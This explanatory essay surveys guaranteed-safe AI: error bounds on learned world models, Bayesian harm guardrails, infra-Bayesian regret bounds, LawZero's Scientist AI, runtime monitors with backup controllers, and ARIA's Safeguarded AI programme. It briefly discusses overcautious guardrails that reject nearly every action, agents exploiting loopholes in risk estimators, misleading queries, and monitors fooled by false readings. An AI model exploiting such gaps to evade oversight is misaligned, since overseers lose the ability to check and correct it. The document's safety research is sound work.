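The other gain comes from correcting errors at each subgoal. Suppose the robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns, and the estimate drifts by up to a millimetre per fine step. After 1,000 steps it could be a metre off. If a floor marker every 100 steps lets the robot measure its position to within 2 centimetres, the estimate is never off by more than 12 centimetres, however long the route. A planner can rely on that figure in advance if someone has shown that the robot will find every marker. The improvement comes from the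 measurements, so a one-level system with the same markers would benefit too.

### Approximate bisimulation

Computer scientists use bisimulation to define irrelevant detail precisely. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels (such as "safe" or "collision"), they give the same reward for each action, and each action has the same chance of leading to any given group of bisimilar states. For example, two warehouse states that differ only in the colour of a wall are bisimilar if the colour affects nothing else. Merging bisimilar states loses no information about future labels or rewards at any horizon.

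Exact bisimilarity is rare, since even a battery at 79% behaves slightly differently from one at 80%. Approximate bisimulation allows small differences. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) states the usual consequence: if the abstraction is accurate to within ε in this sense, the best achievable total reward differs between the real system and the abstract one by at most

ε/(1 − γ).

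The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Setting γ = 0.99 multiplies ε by 100, so the discount acts much like a horizon of 100 steps.

### Measured bounds for learned abstractions

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) turned this theory into a procedure in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*. They first train an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They then train a second network to sort the environment's continuous states into a finite number of groups, and train a simplified agent that receives only a state's group as input. Because the number of groups is finite, a program can compute how often the simplified agent fails in the model.

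A bound links that figure to the real environment. Averaged over the states and actions that occur while the simplified agent runs, the real and modelled chances of an event such as a crash differ by at most

γL/(1 − γ),

where L is the average abstraction error and the chances are discounted. To estimate L, they run the agent and average

1 − (the probability that the model gave to the group that came next).

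About 33,000 steps are enough to estimate this average to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its standard form assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a run resemble each other.

In the 2021 tests, L was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improved the training method and reported these results for γ = 0.99. The fifth column multiplies L by 99, the value of γ/(1 − γ):

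| Simulated task | Groups | Failure chance in the model | L | Bound on the error in that chance | Measured gap in total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 512 | 3.2% | 0.40 | 39.6 | 3.71 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 1,024 | 0% | 0.38 | 37.9 | 2.84 |
| Swing up a two-link arm | 8,192 | 0.2% | 0.65 | 64.3 | 2.22 |
| Land a spacecraft | 16,384 | 7.0% | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.04 |
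| Swing up and hold a pendulum | 8,192 | 3.5% | 0.54 | 53.4 | 4.33 |

The bound is above 1 for all five tasks, so it is vacuous. At this discount, it is informative only if L is below about 0.01, and the best model in the table has an L 13 times that. For the spacecraft, the bound drops below 1 only if γ is below about 0.88, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly eight steps.

The models were better than the bounds suggest. The theory scales rewards to lie between −½ and ½, so discounted totals can range from −50 to 50. The measured gaps were at most 4.33, though each came from only one starting state.

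The method of estimating L is part of the problem. If a worker stands still 90% of the time and the model predicts exactly 90%, the true abstraction error is zero, but the estimate averages 0.18 because it counts as error any probability the model gave to outcomes that didn't occur. Delgrange and colleagues note that unpredictability inflates their estimate. A tighter estimate would need many samples of what happens next from the same state, which are easier to get from a simulator than from a warehouse.

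The guarantee also has conditions that would matter outside a simulator:

- It covers only the simplified agent, so a new policy needs a new estimate.
- It is an average. For two particular states in the same group, the bound grows as the states become rarer. If each accounts for 1% of the running time, the bound is 200 times larger.
- Every state in a group must have the same safety labels, so something must already detect which states are unsafe.
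- The environment must keep returning to the same states, much as in the theorems about competent agents. Resetting a simulator after each episode ensures this.

### When the discarded detail matters

Suppose that one pallet in 200 has a loose strap. The load falls on 40% of trips with a loose strap and on 0.01% of other trips. A coarse model that leaves out the strap predicts a 0.21% chance of a fall on every trip. That is right on average, and the average abstraction error is about 0.004, which would meet the 0.01 threshold above. For a pallet with a loose strap, though, the prediction is wrong by nearly 40 percentage points.

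More data cannot fix this error, because the coarse model has to give one probability for two situations whose real probabilities are 40% and 0.01%. Any number it gives is off by at least about 20 percentage points in one of them. A certified bound that holds for every trip must therefore be at least that large, unless the model includes the strap in its state.

A training method that keeps whatever is predictable won't necessarily keep the strap. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulated environments, an agent shared four rooms with another object that moved by itself and occasionally jumped to a random place. The higher levels kept the agent's position and largely lost the other object's, which was useful because the object was only a distraction. But a warehouse worker also moves independently and is hard to predict far ahead, so a similar hierarchy might lose the worker's position, and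 a top-level guardrail could then not check the distance to people.

LeCun's guardrails at every level partly address this, because the lower levels still represent the worker and can stop the robot. But the lower levels cannot undo a poor choice made at a higher level, such as sending the robot down an aisle too narrow to pass anyone. Stopping there may be safe, but it blocks the aisle.

### Promises between levels

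A more thorough answer is to have the upper level plan with certified ranges instead of single predicted states. For each lower-level skill, engineers would establish a promise. For example:

*If the robot starts within 20 cm of the aisle entrance, its load is secure and nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres per second, then within 90 seconds it will be within 20 cm of the far end, without breaking the one-metre rule, with probability at least 99.9%.*

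The upper level can chain such promises if each skill's end range lies inside the next skill's start range. Over ten aisles, the whole route succeeds with probability at least 99%, because each aisle has at most a 0.1% chance of failure and these chances add up to at most 1%. The upper level does not need to predict the worker's steps, since the promise already allows for them. At the end of each aisle, a runtime monitor can check whether the robot arrived on time and in the right place, so it detects a broken promise after one aisle instead of at the end of the route.

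Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, divide an environment into rooms and train a separate policy for leaving each room by each exit while avoiding danger. Each policy comes with a small finite model and a statistical guarantee on its chance of success. A planner then uses these chances to choose a route on a map of the rooms. They prove that the gap between the whole route's real and predicted chances of success is bounded by the average abstraction errors in the rooms.

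In a simulated grid with moving obstacles, a standard reinforcement-learning method failed to find a policy that reached a distant target. The hierarchical controller reached it with high probability, and its success rates were close to those predicted. Of the hierarchical systems discussed here, this one comes closest to a certified bound on a whole plan, but the guarantee is for a simulated grid and involves the same averaging as the earlier work.

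Promises about individual aisles do not reduce the testing for a single route, but they save testing when several routes share the same type of aisle. Showing 99.9% success for one type of aisle takes about 3,000 crossings without a failure. Showing 99% for a ten-aisle route takes 300 runs without a failure, which is also 3,000 crossings, but the single-aisle results can be reused for any route through aisles of that type. This reuse depends on the robot entering rooms much as it did in testing, since the way it enters a room affects its success rate there. Delgrange and colleagues estimate the entry positions by running a planner that chooses at random, and the final planner may enter rooms differently.

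The promise also has to account for the strap, as it does with the condition "its load is secure". A sensor can check that condition before the robot sets off, and the upper level can then safely leave out the strap as long as the load stays secure. If nobody thought of the strap, tests in which every load was secure would support the promise without the condition, and the upper level would apply it to every pallet. A monitor that checks only arrival times and positions would not detect the omission until a load fell.

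## Probabilistic models that carry their own uncertainty

A model that leaves out loose straps will be wrong about every pallet that has one, even if it is accurate on average. A guardrail could instead keep several theories of the world, including one in which straps slip, and refuse an action if any theory that the evidence still supports predicts harm.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves conditions under which this works. Its theorems put an upper limit on the true probability of harm, which amounts to an error bound on the one quantity the guardrail checks.

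### Three theories about one turn

Here, a theory gives a probability to every possible observation. Each theory starts with a weight, called its prior. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The rescaled weights are called posterior weights.

Suppose three theories start with equal weights. The first gave the recorded data 10 times the probability that the second did, and 90 times the probability that the third did. Their posterior weights are then 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The warehouse robot is about to take a sharp turn with a strapped load on a cold morning:

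| Theory | Weight | Chance that the load falls | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads are stable | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Loads shift in sharp turns | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Straps slip in the cold | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to 0.0068, so the average chance of a fall is about 0.7%. A guardrail that compared this average with a 1% limit would approve the turn. The average is a sensible estimate if the weights are sound, but it is not an upper bound, because the real chance is 50% if straps do slip in the cold.

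### What the theorems prove

The simpler theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that no two theories on the list make identical predictions, and that the observations are independent draws from the true theory. Under these assumptions, the true theory's weight approaches 1 as data accumulate, and after some number of observations N it stays the largest.

From then on, the guardrail can pick the theory with the largest product of weight and chance of harm. That product is at least as large as the true theory's, and the picked theory's weight is no larger than the true theory's, so its chance of harm must be at least as high as the true theory's. In the example, the rule picks the strap theory and gives a bound of 0.5.

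The theorem doesn't specify how large N is, so a designer cannot tell when the guarantee starts. If the strap theory's weight were 0.0015, its product would be 0.00075, and the rule would select one of the other two theories and return 0.01 or 0.001. Either number would be far too low if straps do slip in the cold and the data had not yet shown it.

A robot's observations are not independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the true theory's weight rarely falls far below its starting value, or prior. When the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1/weight never rises, so the chance that 1/weight ever grows 20-fold is at most one in 20. If the true theory starts at 1/3, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight never falls below 1/60. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, its weight always stays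 above δ times its prior.

The guardrail then works as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off α smaller than δ × (the true theory's prior).
2. Rank the theories by weight.
3. Keep each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it.
4. Report the highest chance of harm among the theories kept.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is kept at every step, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true chance of harm for every action the robot considers. This is a strong result because a single δ covers the system's whole lifetime.

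A weaker version of the theorem omits the ranking. Its limit is the largest product of weight and chance of harm, divided by δ × (the true theory's prior). With a prior of 1/3, the limit is 0.3 at 95% confidence and 1.5 at 99%, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

All of these limits apply to one action at a time, so the risks still add up over a long run of actions.

### Choosing the cut-off

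In the three-theory example, the cut-off decides whether the strap theory counts. This table assumes that each theory had a prior of 1/3:

| Cut-off α | Theories kept | Limit on the chance of a fall | Confidence in that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | All three | 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.015 | The first two | 0.01 | 95% |
| 0.1 | The first | 0.001 | 70% |

A designer who wants 99% confidence has to refuse the turn, but one who accepts 95% can allow it under a limit of 1%. If loads are stable, refusing the turn forces a detour every cold morning and prevents almost nothing.

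Refusing to turn also stops the robot from learning whether the strap theory is true. Four cold-morning turns without a fall would cut the theory's weight from 0.01 to about 0.0006, low enough to drop it even at the strictest cut-off in the table. But the guardrail blocks those turns, so somebody would have to run them as a deliberate test in an empty hall.

Bengio and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features earn reward. An unusually high reward makes the game explode, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The 1,024 possible patterns have equal priors, so 95% confidence requires a cut-off below about 0.00005.

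With very low cut-offs, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With cut-offs near 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent died often. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, high cut-offs usually gave an estimate that was too low. The theorem holds, but in this game it covered only settings that were close to useless.

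Keeping unlikely theories does help when the data cannot separate two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors *record* harm. The two agree as long as the sensors work, so data collected during that time cannot separate them, and a low cut-off keeps both. If tampering with the sensors is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

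### When the true theory is not on the list

Everything so far assumes that the true theory has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen when it doesn't. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3.

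With ten more heads than tails, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 in favor of the theory that heads has a 70% chance. A surplus of heads at least that large has an 18% chance of occurring after 100 flips. If tails is the harmful outcome, any cut-off above about 0.0002 then leaves only the 70% theory, and the guardrail reports a limit of 30% when the true chance of harm is 50%. More data does not help, because the weights keep swinging arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

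It would be reassuring if a nearly true theory were enough. When the data are independent and the true theory is missing, the weight does collect on the theories that fit best overall. But the best overall fit can be poor on rare harms. Suppose a load falls on one trip in 1,000, and the list has two theories:

- Theory A is right about everything except falls, to which it gives a chance of one in 10,000.
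- Theory B is right about falls but gives a 53% chance to something harmless that really happens half the time, such as a door being open.

Relative entropy, the usual measure of misfit, is about 0.0014 per trip for A and 0.0018 for B. After 20,000 trips, A will typically outweigh B by a factor of about 3,000, even though A understates the chance of a fall by a factor of ten.

A designer can make it far more plausible that the list of theories contains the true one by including every theory a computer program could express and giving shorter programs higher priors. But this makes the cut-off tiny. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down and its prior is 2^−100, then 95% confidence requires a cut-off below about 4 × 10^−32.

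Such a cut-off keeps far too many theories. For example, a theory might match the truth except that the next left turn causes a disaster. If the exception takes 20 more bits to write, this theory has about a millionth of the true theory's weight, and no past observation can reduce that share. A millionth is far above the cut-off, so the guardrail has to take the theory into account and refuse the turn. The same is true of any action with a short description, so the bound becomes vacuous. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

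### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, has objected to guaranteed safe AI on the grounds that safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own ignorance (quoted by Ammann). A Bayesian guardrail assigns probabilities to the theories on its list, but it cannot represent the possibility that the correct theory is missing from the list.

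*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can use imprecise probability, which replaces a single probability with a set of them. For example, a theory could specify that the chance of a worker stepping back is between 2% and 20%, without favouring any value in that range. This can represent Knightian uncertainty, where no single probability is justified. The theory remains true even if the real chance differs between workers and changes from day to day, as long as it stays within the range.

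For example, the theory that a coin comes up heads between 30% and 70% of the time is true of a fair coin, and it gives a valid upper limit of 70% on the chance of tails.

This weakens the premise that Dietterich criticizes but does not remove it. "Perfect knowledge" isn't necessary, since nobody needs to know the exact probability or the exact theory, but somebody must still know that the chance never exceeds 20% and that the list includes every harmful outcome. Conformal prediction requires neither, but it assumes that future cases resemble past ones.

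### Infra-Bayesianism and its regret bounds

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has developed this idea into a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, working with Alexander Appel on much of it. An infra-Bayesian agent considers many theories, each of which allows a set of probability distributions. It judges a plan by the plan's expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

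Suppose that passing behind the worker earns 10 points if the worker stands still and costs 100 if the worker steps back, while waiting earns 4. If the chance of a step back may be as high as 20%, the worst case for passing is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12,

so the agent waits. It passes only if evidence brings the top of the range below about 5.5%.

If an agent only applied Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set as evidence came in, it could abandon a plan halfway through even though nothing unexpected had happened. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by also tracking the reward they would have expected under each distribution in the situations that did not arise.

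The main results are bounds on regret, which is the reward an agent could have guaranteed itself by knowing the right set-valued theory from the start, minus the learning agent's expected reward. Kosoy has proved regret bounds for problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and an adversary picks each outcome's distribution from the set allowed for that option. She and Appel later extended the results to worlds with finitely many states.

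Regret bounds in this field often grow with the square root of the number of steps, n. If the bound were 10√n and rewards lay between 0 and 1, the average regret would be at most 0.1 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after a million. This answers the coin example, because the agent eventually does nearly as well as if it had known the right theory, even though that theory never gave exact probabilities.

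However, a regret bound does not limit the error of any particular prediction. The agent learns partly by trying things, and a total regret of 1,000 points could include several serious accidents. Like the theorems about competent agents, these guarantees usually hold only if mistakes are recoverable.

The worst case can also be hard to compute. It is easy to find for one step if there are finitely many states and each theory gives a range of probabilities for each outcome, because the worst outcomes get as much probability as their ranges allow. A planner can then work backwards from the last step. But someone has to supply the states and the ranges, and the general regret bounds do not come with an efficient algorithm. Nobody has a practical way to calculate the worst case for a theory that covers everything people and machines might do.

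Probability ranges also widen with the horizon, as other error bounds do. The extreme case is the theory that anything can happen, which is vacuous even though no data can refute it. Sets of probabilities are therefore most useful where someone can justify fairly narrow ranges, such as for the failure rate of a tested brake. Where nobody can, they have the same problem as sets of human behaviours.

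### From an exact posterior to a neural network

The harm bounds use exact posterior weights. A computer can calculate these for 1,024 theories but not for every theory a program could express, so any practical system has to approximate them.

One way to find the most alarming theory is to sample theories in proportion to their weights. In the three-theory example, 100 exact samples miss the strap theory 37% of the time, and the guardrail then reports 0.01 at most. As with tests for rare failures, the number of samples needed to find a theory grows in inverse proportion to its weight. A trained sampler could do worse, because it might never produce that kind of theory.

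*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes proofs of sound bounds, which show that a probability is definitely below some number, from proofs of convergence, which show only that an estimate would become correct with unlimited computation. The post concedes that convergence does not make any given estimate trustworthy, since the calculation may have missed an important possibility, but argues that trust can at least grow with the amount of computation.

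A program can in principle compute a sound bound with finite computation. Suppose it has checked every theory up to a certain length, and the longer ones have a total prior of r. At best, the unchecked theories predicted all the data with certainty, so if the checked theories together gave the data a probability of p, the unchecked ones have at most r/p times the weight of the checked ones.

This bound is usually vacuous. If the best theories found give each of 1,000 observations a probability of 90%, p is about 10^−46. Checking every theory of up to k bits leaves r = 2^−k, so the program would have to reach about 152 bits, or roughly 10^46 theories, before the bound became informative. A tighter bound needs an argument that the unchecked theories cannot fit the data as well as this bound allows.

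Bengio's current project, Scientist AI, would train a neural network to estimate posterior probabilities directly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) assume that as training continues, the share of queries on which the network differs noticeably from the exact posterior shrinks to zero. From this they derive a property they call epistemic caution. For example, the network would almost never estimate a risk at below 1% when the exact posterior put it above 2%.

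If the network's error is at most e, a guardrail can allow for it by lowering its limit by e. With a limit of 1% and an error of 0.3 percentage points, the guardrail would approve only estimates below 0.7%. But with a limit of one in a million, the network would have to be accurate to better than one in a million, and nobody can calculate the exact posterior to check. Bengio and colleagues say their accuracy claims hold as data and computation grow indefinitely, and leave the corrections for finite amounts to future work. So no numerical error bound yet exists for a network trained with finite data and computation.

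The assumption also concerns the queries that occur in use. An agent seeking approval for its actions can change which queries occur, just as a planner's search picks out favourable errors. Bengio and colleagues had already asked in 2024 how to keep an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

### Scientist AI in 2026

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. The design has three parts:

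- The developers rewrite the training data so that it separates facts from claims. A web page that calls a drug safe becomes the fact that its author said so, and whether the drug *is* safe becomes an unknown for the network to estimate.
- The network learns to predict the exact posterior and never gets a reward for what its answers cause. Bengio and colleagues hope that this leaves it with no goals of its own.
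- A guardrail uses the network's own estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much, compared with giving no answer.

The exact posterior can also be wrong if the safety case's assumptions fail. It assumes that some correct theory is expressible and that the data are informative enough. Bengio and colleagues defend the first assumption by allowing programs of any length, but this brings back the problem of tiny priors.

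Their main safety theorem addresses a different worry, that training might accidentally produce a network with systematic errors that let a harmful plan through. They group possible networks by their training loss and prove that

(chance that training produces a dangerous network) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any loss group before training. C limits how much training can increase that share. The inequality follows in a few lines once C exists, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small.

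Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 turns for each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and they call the figure illustrative. Independence would be a poor assumption for a neural network, since one shared mistake, such as reading a certain tone as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors.

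They also acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks in one loss group, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. The theorem does not cover uncoordinated honest mistakes, the errors that an error bound has to limit.

A series of answers can also be unsafe even if each answer is safe on its own. Suppose each answer may raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.1, and the increases add up. After 100 answers, the probability of harm could rise from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment would need a separate argument to rule this out, for instance by dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

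LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its safety case as resting on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee". The paper contains no experiments, and it specifies what rewriting the training data must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. It proposes tests, such as checking whether the network's estimates stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question.

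Money is now less of a constraint for LawZero. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, and in September it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates the risk of actions proposed by systems such as Claude and Gemini.

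In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that the same mathematics could turn the predictor into a capable agent with its guarantees intact. The safety case published in July leaves such agents to future work. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. The first planned product, a guardrail, has a more immediate problem. The safety case also doesn't cover deliberately misleading queries, and the agents a guardrail most needs to stop are the most likely to produce them.

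## Formally specified models checked while the system runs

LawZero's guardrail would depend on a network whose estimates nobody can compare with the exact answer. Engineers can avoid this problem by writing the world model in a mathematical language that people can read and a proof checker can process. Such a model may still be wrong about the world, so designers often add a runtime monitor, which checks that new measurements agree with the model, and a simple backup controller that takes over when they don't.

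### Sound abstractions of physical law

Level 4 on the scale of world models proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. A footnote defines the term with one condition:

f # a ⪯ a # g

- f gives the next state in full physical detail.
- a matches each detailed state with the coarse states that describe it.
- g gives the next state in the coarse model.
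- # means "and then".
- ⪯ means that everything possible on the left is also possible on the right.

The composite f # a advances the world one step and then describes the result coarsely, while a # g describes the current state coarsely and then advances the coarse model one step. The abstraction error of a hierarchical model is the distance between these two results. Soundness requires only that the result of a # g include the result of f # a.

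Suppose a warehouse trolley coasts with its motor off and loses 0.5 metres per second of speed every second. The coarse model has three states: fast (above 1 metre per second, up to 2), slow (up to 1) and stopped. After one second, a trolley moving at 1.8 has slowed to 1.3 and is still fast, but one moving at 1.2 has slowed to 0.7 and is now slow. The coarse model must therefore allow both "fast" and "slow" after "fast". If it allowed only "fast", the condition would fail for the trolley that started at 1.2.

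This coarse model is sound but loose. It allows a trolley to stay fast forever, although a real one is slow within two seconds. If the engineer uses speed bands half a metre per second wide instead, each band leads only to the next one down, and a verifier can prove that the trolley stops within four seconds. (The footnote is more general than this example. Its f and g return probability distributions, and a can match one detailed state with several coarse ones.)

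Sound abstractions can also be chained. If h is a still coarser model that soundly abstracts g through a matching b, then

f # a # b ⪯ a # g # b ⪯ a # b # h,

so h soundly abstracts f. In principle, scientists could use this to go from atoms to fluids to the air in a room without losing soundness, though every level may add outcomes that cannot really occur.

The condition compares only the two models, f and g, so g can inherit f's mistakes. If somebody spills oil on the floor, for example, the trolley loses speed more slowly than f predicts, and g makes the same error. Starting from the laws of particle physics doesn't remove this problem, because predicting friction from them also requires facts about this floor and these wheels. Somebody has to measure those facts and notice when they change.

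### From a proof to a check on measurements

ModelPlex, a method that the computer scientists Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives a monitor from the model itself. It works as follows:

1. Engineers write the controller and the physics as one model, with differential equations for the motion.
2. They prove in a theorem prover that every run of the model from an allowed starting state stays safe.
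3. ModelPlex then takes two successive measurements as unknowns and works out when the model has a run leading from the first to the second. The theorem prover reduces this to a formula in the measured values alone.
4. The system evaluates the formula every time it takes a measurement.

If the formula holds, the latest pair of measurements fits a run of the model. Every such run has been proved safe, so the latest state is safe too. The same argument applies at every step, so the proof about the model covers the real system as long as the checks keep passing.

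Suppose the warehouse robot is braking from 2 metres per second. In the model, its brakes slow it by 3 to 5 metres per second every second. The monitor checks every tenth of a second. After one interval, the speed should be between 1.5 and 1.7 metres per second and the robot should have moved between 17.5 and 18.5 centimetres. A measured speed of 1.6 passes. On an oily floor the robot might slow by only 1.5 metres per second every second, so its speed would be 1.85 and the check would fail.

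Real sensors are noisy. If each speed reading can be off by 0.05, the monitor has to accept any reading from 1.4 to 1.8 to avoid false alarms. A true speed of 1.75 could then pass, so the safety proof must also cover brakes somewhat weaker than the original model assumed.

The oily floor also shows that an alarm can be correct but too late. The model assumes brakes that stop the robot within 0.67 metres, but the actual brakes need 1.33 metres. If a rack stands 0.70 metres ahead, the monitor raises the alarm after a tenth of a second, but the robot still hits the rack at about 1.4 metres per second.

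ModelPlex therefore adds forward-looking checks. One verifies that the proof allows the controller's chosen action before the robot carries it out. Another verifies that the robot would still be safe at the end of the next interval if the physics departed from the model by a stated amount. Someone has to choose that amount, so the designer still needs a bound on the model's error, but only over a very short horizon.

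### Backup controllers and short deployments

A monitor is useful only if the system can do something safe after an alarm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, which has two controllers. The advanced controller can be a large neural network that nobody understands. The backup controller is simple, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in any state within a "recoverable set". Before each action, the system predicts which state the advanced controller would lead to. If that state might lie outside the recoverable set, the backup controller takes over while the system is still inside it.

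The advanced controller does not need a long-range guarantee, because every step it takes ends in a state the backup controller can handle. The proof has the same form as the proof of a safe distance between two cars.

For the robot, suppose the backup brakes by at least 1.5 metres per second every second, even on oil, and a worker may walk straight towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The robot must keep one metre away while it moves. It then needs these gaps:

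| Robot's speed | Gap needed to brake now | Gap needed to carry on for 0.1 s | Gap needed to carry on for 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2.3 m | 2.6 m | 3.6 m |
| 2 m/s | 4.3 m | 4.7 m | 6.1 m |

Checking more often lets the robot work much closer to people. A faster backup also helps, because the model has to be right until the backup finishes. A robot that can stop needs about a second, but an electricity grid may need much longer to reach a stable state, and switching it off is itself harmful.

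The backup's safety proof also needs to rely on weaker assumptions than the advanced controller's. If both proofs assumed a dry floor, the oil that triggered the alarm would invalidate the backup's proof too. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) calls for a backup that performs the task less well but satisfies the safety specification in a wider variety of situations.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. Shorter periods are easier to verify but leave the verifier less time to prepare the next certificate.

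Renewing a certificate does not reduce risk by itself. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of failing each day, the guaranteed probability of a year without failure is only 69%, whether the operator issues one annual certificate or 365 daily ones. Daily renewal helps if each new certificate uses new information, for instance if an inspector measures the floor's friction every morning and keeps the robot off the floor when it is slippery.

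### Harm that a monitor cannot prevent

An alarm prevents harm only if

(time to detect the problem) + (time for the backup to work) < (time until the harm is irreversible).

On the oily floor, the robot reaches the rack after about 0.4 seconds, but detection and braking take about 1.3 seconds. A faster sensor would not let it stop in time, so the robot has to drive more slowly or test its brakes before it comes near the rack.

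Checks made while the system runs can detect delayed harm too late to prevent it. Suppose an AI system orders medicines for a group of hospitals every day, and a bad order causes a shortage six weeks later. Stock levels may agree with the model until then, so the system could place about 40 more orders before the first bad one is detected. The backup controller would then take over during a shortage it cannot quickly fix.

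If nobody measures a harm, the detection time is infinite. For example, a monitor that records positions and speeds cannot detect a frayed strap or a worker's slowly worsening hearing. An adversary could also hide harm by feeding the monitor false readings that fit the model. A long run of passed checks gives little evidence about kinds of action the system has not yet tried.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the software engineer behind the widely used testing library Hypothesis, commented under Ammann's post that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" if one believed there was a guarantee. Monitoring still has a purpose, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. But he has a point, because the word "guaranteed" tends to hide how little the monitor adds for harms that are irreversible, delayed or unmeasured. For those harms, the guarantee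 is only as good as the assumptions that engineers checked beforehand.

### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to build this kind of system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it in 2024 around a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write a model of part of the world and a safety specification, and people would audit both. Other AI systems would search for proofs and train controllers that were easy to verify. A small proof checker would determine what the controllers could do.

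By the end, Dalrymple wanted to show an AI system outperforming existing operations, with a quantitative guarantee, in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He also hoped that if governments and companies saw that such systems were feasible within about 15 years and profitable along the way, they might agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

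A domain qualified only if scientists already understood it and could measure it in enough detail, and if small differences in starting conditions did not dominate the outcome. Its difficulty was meant to come from having many interacting parts. Power grids, supply chains and mobile networks meet these criteria much better than a conversation does.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of the programme, which would have given £18 million to a single organisation. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview on ARIA's website, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, so general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the money was meant to develop. For that reason, Dalrymple said, ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. It decided to expand the software tools instead.

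ARIA later dropped its planned second round of physical applications too. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release risky models openly. Demonstrating a safer way to deploy AI is less useful if everyone already has access to the riskier way. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The plans compare as follows:

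| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that gatekeepers work and build agreement to use them | Make society more resilient through fast, cheap verification |
| The £18 million | Machine learning at one organisation | Open-source modelling and proof tools |
| First applications | Physical systems such as energy and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
| Role of frontier AI | ARIA adapts it for the gatekeeper | Large groups of AI agents use ARIA's tools |

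The cybersecurity work has its own £20 million call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026). Three to six "blue teams" will build software components with proofs of their main security properties, and a separate "red team" will try to break them. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building, one for attacks and one for choosing the next target. ARIA has accepted blue-team proposals on a rolling basis since the first deadline, 1 July 2026.

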